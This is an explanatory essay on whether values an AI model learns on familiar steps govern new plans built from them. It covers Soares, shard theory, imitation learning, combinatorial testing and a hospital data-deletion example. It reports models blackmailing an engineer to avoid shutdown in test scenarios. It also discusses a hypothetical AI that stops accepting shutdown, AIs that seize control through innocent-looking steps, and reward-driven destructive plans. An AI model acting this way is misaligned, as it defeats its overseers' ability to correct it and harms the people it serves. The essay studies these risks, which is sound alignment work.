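# Do values learned on familiar steps carry over to new plans built from them?

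## What does it mean to say that a new plan is made of familiar steps?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values, worry about plans that no person has thought of. A system that plans better than its makers may come up with plans unlike anything in its training, and its makers won't have been able to show it which ones are acceptable. Some optimists reply that such plans are less unfamiliar than they seem. Simplicia, the optimist in the fictional dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, comes close to this view when she describes a model's work as a generalization of the reasoning steps a human would use. If a new plan only rearranges steps the system already knows, the values it learned on those steps should govern the whole plan.

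Here, a step is one action or piece of reasoning, described in enough detail for someone to judge it. A plan is an ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal, whether the agent writes it out in advance or forms it while acting. Learned values are dispositions, acquired in training, that make a model favour some actions and outcomes and avoid others. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model cares about anything.

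### Where a model's skills and values come from

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides their training into two stages. In pretraining, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then turns this base model into one that *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes as following instructions, specializing in tasks and behaving helpfully.

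Post-training has two main methods, and the difference between them matters for new plans. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, as *Select and Improve* (2026) sets it out, starts from a fixed set of prompts paired with good responses and maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

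In words, training makes the supplied responses more likely. Reinforcement learning starts from prompts alone and maximizes

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)],$$

where the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct or good response and 0 for any other. Here $y$ comes from the model itself. It produces responses, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward, including solutions that nobody wrote down for it. Note also that $R$ attaches a single number to the whole response, however many steps it contains. A good score does not identify which steps deserved it.

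The reward can come from human ratings, which developers usually use to teach manners and caution, or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Much of a model's ability to carry out long chains of reasoning comes from this stage because, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pretraining data seldom contain the patterns or feedback that such reasoning needs. An atomic skill is a single operation, such as looking up the size of a file or working out a monthly cost, that a model can already perform before it is asked to combine it with others.

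Values seem to settle fairly early in post-training. In experiments on the openly available Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models, *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that a model's values come mostly from supervised fine-tuning and that later training on human preferences rarely realigns them. Similarly, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, report in *Teaching Claude Why* that improvements they made before reinforcement learning lasted through it. However, that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, according to the shorter version of the report, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. So neither result settles what happens to values when developers later reward a model for finishing long and difficult tasks.

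### How an ordinary request leads to something new

In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a person asks an AI system to plan a trip, and the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. Thousands of people have made similar requests, but this itinerary may never have existed before.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. Suppose an agent knows 1,000 steps and makes plans five steps long. It can form $1{,}000^5$ sequences, which is a million billion. If its training had contained a trillion different sequences, it would have met one in a thousand of them. This fraction is the coverage of the training data, the share of possible combinations of a given size that appears in it. Most of the sequences would be nonsense, but the number of sensible ones also grows as plans get longer. A model shows compositional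 generalization when it performs correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

Current systems assemble such combinations all the time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. AI agents are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a computer's file system. They choose an action, look at the result and then choose the next one.

Whether good behaviour carries over to new plans is a question about distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use. Kutasov and colleagues describe an example. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training meant to make them harmless consisted of chat. That had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but it was not enough in fictional test scenarios where a model acted on its own with tools and sometimes blackmailed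 an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers think that the model, lacking guidance for such settings, fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The same work also includes evidence that values can carry over to quite different situations. A small set of chat transcripts, in which Claude advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, brought the rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios to zero or close to it, even though the transcripts involved no tools and the AI in them faced no dilemma itself. But a model could recognize blackmail as wrong in a single step, so the result is better evidence about new settings than about new combinations of steps.

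How far a new situation is from the training examples, and in which direction, therefore matters more than whether it is new. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, illustrates this with a network that has learned to recognize forks with three tines and with five. A four-tined fork is new to the network, but it falls between familiar cases. A six-tined fork resembles the training examples in material, shape and lighting, but has more tines than any of them. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table, differs from the examples in several ways. Calling a new plan a combination of familiar steps implies that it is like the four-tined fork. The essay says that judgements about right and wrong might generalize that well, though only "in a very optimistic scenario", and it compares the leap from chatbot to running the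 world to the wooden fork.

An agent can also cause a shift itself. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls it "auto-induced distribution shift" when a system's own behaviour alters the data it meets. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats such shifts as one setting in which a system that behaved well in training goes on to pursue an unintended goal. Plans are full of mild shifts like this because each step changes the world a little, so the fifth step takes place in circumstances that the first four created. An ordinary request can therefore end in an unfamiliar situation without any unusual input from outside.

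### The argument in three premises

With these terms in hand, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. A new plan is a combination of familiar steps.
2. Learned values judge each familiar step correctly.
3. A plan whose steps are all acceptable is acceptable.

Therefore learned values cover the new plan.

The reasoning is valid. Suppose a new plan is unacceptable. By premise 3, at least one of its steps is unacceptable. By premise 1 that step is familiar, and by premise 2 it conflicts with the model's values. A model that acts on its values would then decline the step, and the plan would not be completed. This argument relies on step-level judgement, which means approving or rejecting each step as it comes, so no human or machine has to examine the plan as a whole.

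Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 depends largely on how finely a plan is described, since almost any plan consists of familiar steps if the steps are as small as keystrokes. The issue is whether a new plan's steps are still familiar when they are described in enough detail to judge them. Premise 2, a claim about what training achieves, has to hold for a step in the middle of a long task as well as for the same step alone. The most direct evidence on it is therefore whether safety training holds when AI agents take many actions in sequence.

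Premise 3 differs in kind because it concerns the structure of value and would be true or false even if no AI existed. Testing it means asking when acceptable steps add up to an acceptable plan. Since pieces of reasoning are steps too, it also means asking whether a deceptive plan can form from thoughts that each look harmless. At least one developer distrusts the premise when it is applied to reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, warns that Claude may talk itself into some unusual action "through a sequence of plausible-looking reasoning steps". Misuse offers a practical parallel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output from a model by splitting a request into smaller pieces. Safeguards can therefore pass each piece without detecting what the pieces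 are for.

### The hospital's storage bill

A hospital keeps two copies of its patient records, one on its own servers and one at a remote data centre. It asks an AI agent to cut the storage bill. Deleting either copy alone is acceptable because it saves money and the other copy survives, but deleting both destroys the records.

The plan requires no unusual skill or bad intent. Deleting a redundant copy is routine, and an agent could have encountered each deletion many times in training, with approval each time. Either deletion alone would leave the hospital with a copy of its records, but the two together destroy the records. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more steps together that is not the sum of their separate effects. The result is an emergent harm, which is a harm caused by a combination of steps but not by any one of them alone.

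Better values would not obviously help if the agent applies them to one step at a time. Anthropic asks Claude to give proper weight to how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than one that is bad but recoverable, which is the right concern for a hospital's records. But an agent that considers deleting the local and remote copies separately will judge each loss recoverable, because the other copy would remain.

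A defender of the argument can fairly object that once the local copy is gone, deleting the remote copy means deleting the last copy. That is a different step from deleting a spare, and a plainly unacceptable one, so premise 3 survives. This objection works if the agent judges each step in light of everything earlier steps have changed. But the agent learned to approve "delete the remote copy" in situations where a local copy existed, and its own first action has just removed that copy. The agent now has to notice the change, and premises 1 and 2 have to cover the step under its new description. If the agent approves both deletions in advance, or passes them to two subordinate agents that work at the same moment, each check can find the other copy still in place.

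### Judging the whole plan instead

An optimist can also give up premise 3 and keep the conclusion. In this version of the argument, the model can predict what a new plan would lead to from how its familiar steps combine, and it uses its learned values to judge that result correctly. This is plan-level judgement, which means approving or rejecting a plan by its expected overall result. An agent capable of it would predict that the two deletions together leave the hospital with no records, and would make only one of them or ask first.

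The idea has some support in how people behave. *Broadening the training set for alignment* says that humans can apply their goals to new situations as soon as they can understand and influence them, although it adds that this seems true only of some people in some situations. Anthropic similarly prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules often fail to cover a situation and partly because it thinks judgement tends to generalize better. This is a reasonable working belief about training, but Anthropic also concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

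Plan-level judgement exists to catch emergent harms like the hospital's, so they are no objection to it. It does depend on two other conditions, which discussions of the subject often conflate. The model must be able to compose its skills, so that it works out what the steps do jointly, and its values must respond properly to what it has worked out. An agent could destroy the hospital's records because it never worked out the combined effect of the two deletions. Or it could foresee the loss and go ahead because its training had rewarded lower bills and had never attached much weight to such a loss. Greater capability might fix the first agent but would only make the second more effective, so the two need different remedies even though the outcome is the same.

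The first requirement is a question for research on what lets a neural network handle combinations it has never seen, and on whether language models combine skills they learned separately. Meeting that requirement would still leave open the second one, and whether judging the whole plan solves the problem.

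## Why do optimists expect learned values to cover new plans?

The optimistic argument is largely a reply to a pessimistic one. In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that AI systems' capabilities will generalize further than their alignment. He expects that some system will eventually start to work well far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the good behaviour its makers saw in training will then turn out to be shallow and fail to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

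### The claim that optimists answer

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread an animal's genes, which biologists call increasing its inclusive genetic fitness, but it never gave any animal the aim of spreading them. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Humans later became able to reason about fitness, but they still did not adopt it as a goal, and they even invented condoms.

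Condoms are a useful test case for the idea that values carry over from familiar steps. People still had the same sex drive and performed the same act, but condoms broke the usual link between sex and pregnancy. The drive didn't change in response, because it had only ever been tied to the act.

Soares expects something similar from AI because he thinks training draws systems towards good reasoning in a way that it doesn't draw them towards good values. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and choose effective means. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as every case of counting apples shares the same arithmetic, so a system that learns part of it tends to learn the rest. The system's goals can vary independently of how well it reasons, and no comparable force pulls them towards what its makers want. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp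 Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky on the same asymmetry. When an agent has a false belief, "reality hits back", because its predictions fail and training corrects them. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training case but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

In Soares's essay, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because seeing bad situations clearly helps with any goal, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because staying switched on also helps with almost any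 goal.

Soares is disputing the second of the three premises. On this view, the system judged familiar steps correctly in training, but for reasons that no longer hold once it can do much more. Soares admits that he is summarizing this position more than arguing for it. He also says that an AI's correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence against his view, and that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived. That makes the thesis hard to test, and the case for it depends heavily on the evolutionary analogy, which optimists dispute.

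### Models that take human steps

Simplicia, the optimist in the fictional dialogue, supports her claim that language models generalize from human reasoning steps by pointing to existing systems such as SayCan and Voyager. In SayCan, a language model turns a remark about a spill into subtasks for a robot: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it over. Voyager plays Minecraft by asking GPT-4 what to attempt next and having it write the code. She sees human common sense in these systems, which do not search through all possible plans for the highest-scoring one.

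She also observes that when language models stop resembling human writers, for instance by repeating one phrase over and over, they stop being useful. Competence and good behaviour fail together, which goes more directly against Soares's expectation that competence will survive without good behaviour.

Her opponent, Doomimir, answers that predicting people is different from sharing their aims. He imagines captors who force an intelligent alien to act in a play. Even if she learns her lines perfectly, the director can infer almost nothing from her performance as an obedient character about what she will do after the show. Simplicia replies that the alien arrived with her own goals and learned the lines to serve them, while a language model has only what training put there. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't establish what training put there.

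Doomimir also says that an AI on its way to taking control could begin with innocent-looking actions, each of which fits its idea of obeying orders or asking for clarification. This challenges premise 3, that acceptable steps make an acceptable plan, and Simplicia never answers it. She grants that we should expect obedience to break down somewhere between present systems and a superintelligence. She claims only that nobody has shown where it will break down, and that ordinary engineering is not obviously doomed to fail.

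### The argument from accurate imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind offer a stricter version of the appeal to human behaviour. They consider an advanced AI that learns purely by supervised imitation of people. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be easy to tell apart from any person, which would make it a very poor imitation. Because an advanced imitator would be a good imitation, it very probably would not do both.

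The optimists' argument requires a plan as a whole to resemble something a person would do. It doesn't depend on anyone having judged the individual steps, or on acceptable steps making an acceptable plan.

The hospital's records show why the distinction matters. Suppose that human administrators delete the local copy in half of all cases and the remote copy in the other half, but never both. An imitator that learned only how often people take each step, without regard to earlier steps, would make each deletion half the time and would destroy the records in a quarter of cases. Every step would match the human frequency exactly. To copy people properly, the imitator has to learn how likely each action $a_i$ is given all the earlier ones, because the probability of a whole course of action is

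$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

An imitator that gets every factor right never deletes the second copy after the first. But small errors accumulate. If an average of one in a thousand of its steps is one no human would take, about 63 per cent of its thousand-step plans will contain at least one such step, although most of these steps would presumably be harmless.

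Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper deals with ways an inhuman aim might arise inside an imitator, which is roughly the problem of the alien actress in technical form. In one of these, which they trace to Yudkowsky, good prediction requires choices about where to direct attention, and the part of the system that makes those choices might realize that control over the world would help it predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would favour the simplest model of its own actions that fits its experience. Its choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest model includes no effects on the outside world, and the part has no reason to seek any. This seems plausible to those of us who accept Occam's razor, but nobody has tested which model a learned subroutine would prefer.

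The argument says an imitator of humans is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because no human has caused one. By the same reasoning, it is unlikely to produce any plan that no human would come up with. This is awkward for optimists about new plans, because those are the plans that worry people in alignment. An imitator can form new combinations, as people do every day, but the further a plan goes beyond what a person would do, the less the argument applies to it.

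### Values that act while a plan forms

Shard theory tries to explain how people come to avoid terrible plans and how a neural network might do the same. Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, explained it on the podcast AXRP in 2023. According to the theory, reward shapes a system as a chisel shapes wood, but the system does not come to want reward itself. This shaping leaves behind many separate influences on the system's decisions, each active only in certain contexts. These influences are called shards, and together they make up the system's values.

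Pope thinks that values both bias which plans come to mind and rank the plans that do. People who wonder how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think first of firefighters rescuing her. Hardly anyone starts with an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. So values have already narrowed the options before anyone compares them. A thought can also activate a shard. A person who notices that their thinking is turning rude may steer away from it without any outside reward.

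This gives optimists a way to explain how learned values could cover new plans. If a model builds a plan step by step, its learned values can influence every step, and the half-finished plan is part of the context they respond to. Familiar values would then shape even a new plan as the model built it. In principle, those values could even respond to a dangerous combination of steps as it formed.

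The same mechanism also explains how a value could fail to influence a plan, since a shard has no effect if its context never arises. For example, an aversion to destroying the last copy of something would stop the hospital's agent only if the agent recognized the remote copy as the last one.

Pope describes an experiment that shows how hard it can be to know which influences training has produced. Researchers trained an agent to go through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the upper right. Alex Turner's group later studied the agent and found two influences that depended on context. The agent headed for the cheese if it was nearby, and otherwise for the upper right. Pope finds this fairly reassuring because the agent kept doing what it had done in training, although the result was not what the designers had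 intended.

Another finding Pope reports is more troubling for premise 2. Language models can represent internally whether one sentence logically implies another. Yet when researchers train such a model further to classify sentence pairs this way, it sometimes relies on how many words the sentences share. It then gets the training examples right but fails on different ones. A model might likewise represent harm internally and still base its refusals on something that merely accompanied harm in training. Pope adds that the choice of training data predicts whether a model will use the relevant concept or something that accompanies it, so developers have some control over this.

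Pope believes that alignment generalizes much further than capabilities, the reverse of Soares's thesis. Nobody knows the first twenty proteins needed to build a molecular nanofactory, he says, but it is clear that the finished factory should not take anyone apart. (Beren Millidge makes the related claim that judging is easier than generating.) Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that skills such as precise control of the physical world are useful for many purposes and get a clear training signal, while people's judgements of what is good are fallible. Pope replied that an AI needs data from a new field to become competent in it, and that people could use the same data to check its plans.

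The nanofactory example is about an outcome, so it supports plan-level judgement. It gives no reason to think that approving each of the twenty proteins separately amounts to approving the factory. Pope also doesn't claim that shard theory guarantees good values. He points out that some humans are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about humans.

### Reducing the distance from training

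Another optimistic approach is to broaden training so that new situations are more like those the model has already seen. Seth Herd, whose essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* supplied the fork examples, wants developers to train models directly on the decisions with the highest stakes. In one of his scenarios, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, a strong argument convinces the model that its real goal is something other than being a helpful assistant. Developers would generate many versions of each scenario, with varied settings and details, and mix a small proportion of them into ordinary training.

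Herd warns that this could backfire. For example, developers could train a system to reason very well and seek power ruthlessly, then add a last round of training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. He would expect a strong reasoner to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. He also says that his proposal does not directly address systems that develop their own objective during training, and that little research has tested it on alignment.

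The proposal could make premise 2 true of more steps. It suits dangers that are concentrated in a single decision, as both of these are. The hospital plan may contain no such decision if the agent considers the two deletions separately. Developers also can't train on every combination of steps, because there are far too many.

In 2025, one optimist made a more modest argument that it would be enough to trust an AI on year-long machine learning research tasks after training it on similar tasks. Nobody would need to trust it across an extreme distribution shift, such as the one from research assistant to ruler of the world. AIs trusted with this research could help build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next. Each generation would face only a modest shift, and more labour would be available for oversight as the systems became more capable.

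A critic replied that small risks compound. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each handover, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten and a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty. Another critic pointed out that a year of research calls for general reasoning, and that an agent capable of it can also ask why it is doing the research. A further difficulty is that a year-long task is a very long plan, so two tasks can closely resemble each other and still contain quite different sequences of steps.

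### Who asserts which premise

None of these optimists states the three-premise argument in full. It is a reconstruction from claims they make for other purposes.

Simplicia comes closest to asserting premise 1, but saying that models generalize from human reasoning steps is weaker than saying that every step of a new plan is familiar. Pope gives a reason to believe premise 2, and Herd gives a way to make it true more often, but neither claims that it already holds in general. Nobody here asserts premise 3. Cohen and Hutter do not need it because they compare whole courses of action, and Pope does not need it for the nanofactory because he judges the result. The best optimistic material therefore gives much more support to the version of the argument in which an AI judges a plan as a whole than to the version in which good steps are enough.

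### When an AI learns on its own

Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly talking about different systems, and that whether optimism is reasonable depends on how far an AI learns autonomously. He describes scientific progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on them to generate more. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that ran the whole loop by itself could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

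Each discovery would also give the AI new options, so the loop itself keeps producing distribution shifts. Capabilities survive these shifts because experiments and consistency checks work in every field, but no such test corrects values. The loop is also a problem for premise 1, since an AI that invents new concepts and technologies can gain new steps as well as new combinations of old ones.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that biological evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he uses a story instead, in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in the Africa of the time and leaves them alone. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, even though the drives she installed are all still there. Byrnes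 leaves open whether she should be pleased, since people do still have children, but she would certainly be surprised. AI developers who design a system's drives carefully could be surprised in the same way.

When people do the selection and accumulation themselves, they can judge each new option as it comes up. Byrnes believes that a lot of optimism comes from this arrangement, which was how people used language models when he wrote. He judged that the public models of the time did not run the full loop to any significant degree, but he does not expect the arrangement to last. He also thinks that people who hope AI will replace human alignment researchers have the order wrong, because a system able to do that would already be running the loop they want it to make safe.

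Optimists can reply that good motives will persist while the AI runs the loop. Byrnes considers this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and would want to know more about the training method. They can also reply that developers have better tools than Ev had. One reader of the review argued that the anecdotes, court rulings and philosophy books in a model's training data specify what people want in far more detail than a few drives do. Byrnes answered that the shift he worries about has not happened yet, so the behaviour of existing models cannot show whether he is right. That is reasonable, but it makes his concern, like Soares's, hard to test in advance.

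### Does reinforcement learning weaken the case?

After training models to imitate people, developers reward them for correct answers and finished tasks, which could make the models' plans less human. These authors argue for and against this worry, but none reports an experiment that measures how human-like a model's plans remain after such training.

Pope thinks that reinforcement learning changes less than it might seem to. In theory, he says, it is equivalent to sampling from the pretrained model on the condition that the result gets a high reward. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the pretrained model's probabilities, with a reward $R$ of 1 or 0 as before. For every rewarded response, the probability after training is then

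$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{p(y \mid x)}{P(R=1 \mid x)},$$

where the denominator is the chance that the pretrained model earns the reward. Every other response gets a probability of zero. Because the denominator is the same for all rewarded responses, the odds between any two of them do not change. If a decent solution was fifty times as likely as a destructive one before training, it still is.

However, a human-like starting point gives less protection when human-like methods rarely work. As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 plans from the pretrained model, 100 succeed by decent means and 2 by destructive means, and that the reward does not detect the destruction. After training, about 2 per cent of the model's plans are destructive. On a harder task, perhaps only 1 decent plan in 1,000 succeeds, while the 2 destructive plans still do. After training on that task, two thirds of the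 model's plans are destructive, although the pretrained model proposed destructive plans no more often than on the easier task.

Actual training can also depart from Pope's idealization. The reinforcement learning objective is expected reward, with no term for resemblance to people, so a model that gave the same successful response every time would get the maximum score, however strange the response. Developers can choose to add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Pope mentions a language model that developers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. It turned every conversation towards a wedding party and, when it couldn't, apparently ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party.

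Rewarding results weakens the imitation argument most, because resemblance to a human is no longer the only target of training. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to supervised imitation and say that some other kinds of AI deserve concern. Simplicia's argument is weaker too, because reward can strengthen useful reasoning steps that no person wrote down.

Shard theory still applies, since it describes what reward does to a learner. But it predicts that the learner's values will reflect whatever earned reward, and an automatic check that a task is finished doesn't measure what the agent did along the way. A model trained on thousands of tasks checked this way would probably acquire strong influences in favour of finishing. Whether other influences hold them back would depend on how often training had also rewarded restraint partway through long tasks.

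## Are the steps of a new plan as familiar as they look?

The optimistic argument's first premise is that a new plan combines familiar steps. Whether that is true depends partly on how much detail goes into describing a step.

### Choosing a level of description

Premise 1 is trivially true if we describe a plan as a string of keystrokes, because every plan is familiar at that level. A complete history of the hospital's two deletions would make it trivially false, since that history would include the date, the contents of every file and the state of every server, and nothing exactly like it has ever happened before.

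The claim that a new plan's steps are familiar is informative only if each step is described in enough detail for someone to judge it good or bad. Nobody can approve or reject the letter "d", and "delete a file" is still too vague. "Delete the remote copy of the records while the local copy exists" is specific enough. But each detail that makes a step easier to judge also makes it rarer in training. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts affect whether a deletion is acceptable, such as whether another copy exists, whether the owner has agreed and whether the law requires keeping the file. "Delete a file" then becomes 1,024 different steps.

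The argument works only if the step is familiar at the level of detail at which the model judges it. It is easy to switch levels without noticing, for example by calling a step familiar because agents delete files all the time, then crediting the model with a judgement that depends on whether this file is the last copy. The model may not need to have met all 1,024 versions, especially if each fact counts for or against deletion separately. But it would then be generalizing to versions it had not seen, and premise 1 would no longer be enough.

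### Counting the combinations

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of step at the right level of description, and training contains $10^8$ ten-step plans drawn at random. There are $1{,}000^{10}=10^{30}$ possible ordered plans of that length, so nearly all of them are new to the model. But the model may have seen many of the smaller combinations of steps within a new plan.

A ten-step plan contains 45 pairs of steps, if we keep their order but allow other steps in between. It also contains 120 triples and 252 groups of five. In general, the average number of times that training contains a particular group of $k$ steps is

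$$\frac{10^8\binom{10}{k}}{1{,}000^k}.$$

| Steps in group | Possible groups | Groups in each plan | Average appearances of each group | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $10^6$ | 45 | 4,500 | practically 100% |
| 3 | $10^9$ | 120 | 12 | over 99.99% |
| 4 | $10^{12}$ | 210 | 0.021 | about 2% |
| 5 | $10^{15}$ | 252 | 0.000025 | about 0.0025% |

A new plan drawn at random will almost certainly contain only familiar groups of three steps and only unfamiliar groups of five. Whether the plan counts as familiar therefore depends on how many steps must interact to change the verdict on it. A thousand times as many plans in the data would extend the same coverage to groups only about one step larger.

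Real plans are not random, and they use some steps more often than others. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 kinds of step account for 90 per cent of all the steps in training. About 77 per cent of the possible groups of five common steps would then appear at least once, so ordinary plans would be much more familiar than the table suggests. But fewer than 2 per cent of the possible triples made up entirely of uncommon steps would appear. Uneven data therefore strengthens the case for optimism about ordinary plans and weakens it for unusual ones, which are the plans that worry alignment researchers.

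The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because logs of good work tend to lack combinations of steps that people avoid as harmful. For example, competent administrators rarely delete both copies of their records, so logs of their work will contain few examples of the two deletions together.

The count also depends on the level of description. If each of the 1,000 kinds of step splits into 1,024 versions, there are about a million kinds of step and a trillion ordered pairs. The same training data then covers less than half a per cent of the pairs, even though it contains each single step about a thousand times on average. (How much coverage a neural network needs before it handles the remaining combinations correctly is a separate, empirical question.)

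### How many conditions does it take to cause a failure?

Software testers have a similar problem. A program with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has $10^{20}$ combinations, and a tester may have time for a few hundred. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo therefore looked at how many conditions had to coincide to trigger real failures (*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, 2004). If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

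Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his co-authors at NASA analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 109 recalls of medical devices with faulty software. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of those flaws, and no failure needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, six is still the most any failure has needed, after thousands of failure reports.

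This greatly reduces the number of tests needed for thorough testing, because each test checks many combinations at once. In the program with 20 inputs, each test includes 4,845 groups of four settings. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every possible group of four settings, out of $10^{20}$ possible tests.

I think this is the best evidence for premise 1, although it comes from a different field.

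If harmful plans resemble software failures, the harm in most of them will depend on one or two steps or facts. The training data in the example covers every pair of steps thousands of times, and the hospital's loss comes from an interaction between two steps.

This support is limited, however, because although most failures need only one or two conditions, some need four to six, and the example covers only about 2 per cent of groups of four. Results also differ between systems. When other researchers tested all pairs of input values in planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, they caught over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

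More importantly, Kuhn and colleagues say that testing small combinations can stand in for testing everything only if the software's variables take few values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. A plan is a sequence of events, often in a world with many possible states. There is some evidence that a program's surroundings matter too. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* that bugs which depend on indirect factors as well as direct inputs tend to need more conditions to trigger them.

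The record may also be missing the most complicated failures. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions each failure needed, and failures that need many are presumably harder to reproduce and explain. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that this kind of testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

Finally, a tester who tries a bad combination can usually see the program fail, but a model trained on one learns to avoid it only if something marks the result as bad. If the reward measures only the storage bill, thousands of examples of the two deletions would teach the model to make both.

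### Familiar steps in unfamiliar states

Some failures need only one condition, but one that has never come up before. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed to convert a number because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. Converting a number is a routine step, but the software was performing it in an unfamiliar state.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase in the way. Reaching for the mug is a familiar step, but nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but Plaut argues that they cannot add everything, partly because the world keeps changing after training ends.

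A plan makes this problem worse because each step affects the state in which the next one happens. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that when a system learns to copy an expert's actions, the loss in performance from its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), then the imitator $\hat{\pi}$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

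$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra loss can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ units. If each error added one unit of loss and had no further effect, the extra loss would be only $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ units.

The difference arises because, after its first error, the imitator may be in a state that the expert never visited, where the measured error rate guarantees nothing. In the worst case, all of its errors are concentrated on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10 per cent chance of an error on the first step, and that error could lead to a loss of one unit on every step, or 100 units in total. The expected loss is therefore 10 units, compared with about 5 if the errors are spread evenly over the steps.

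The theorem applies to restraint as well as skill. An agent might learn from demonstrations when to stop and ask for permission, but it learns this in the states the demonstrators reached. After it makes a mistake, it may have no relevant example to follow.

### When errors compound less

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later work identifies conditions under which the damage is smaller. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some problems produce quadratic growth, but they also offer a method, DAgger, that can avoid it. DAgger lets the imitator act and records the states it reaches. The expert then supplies the right action for each of those states, and the imitator trains on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the training data include states that the imitator reached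 through its own mistakes.

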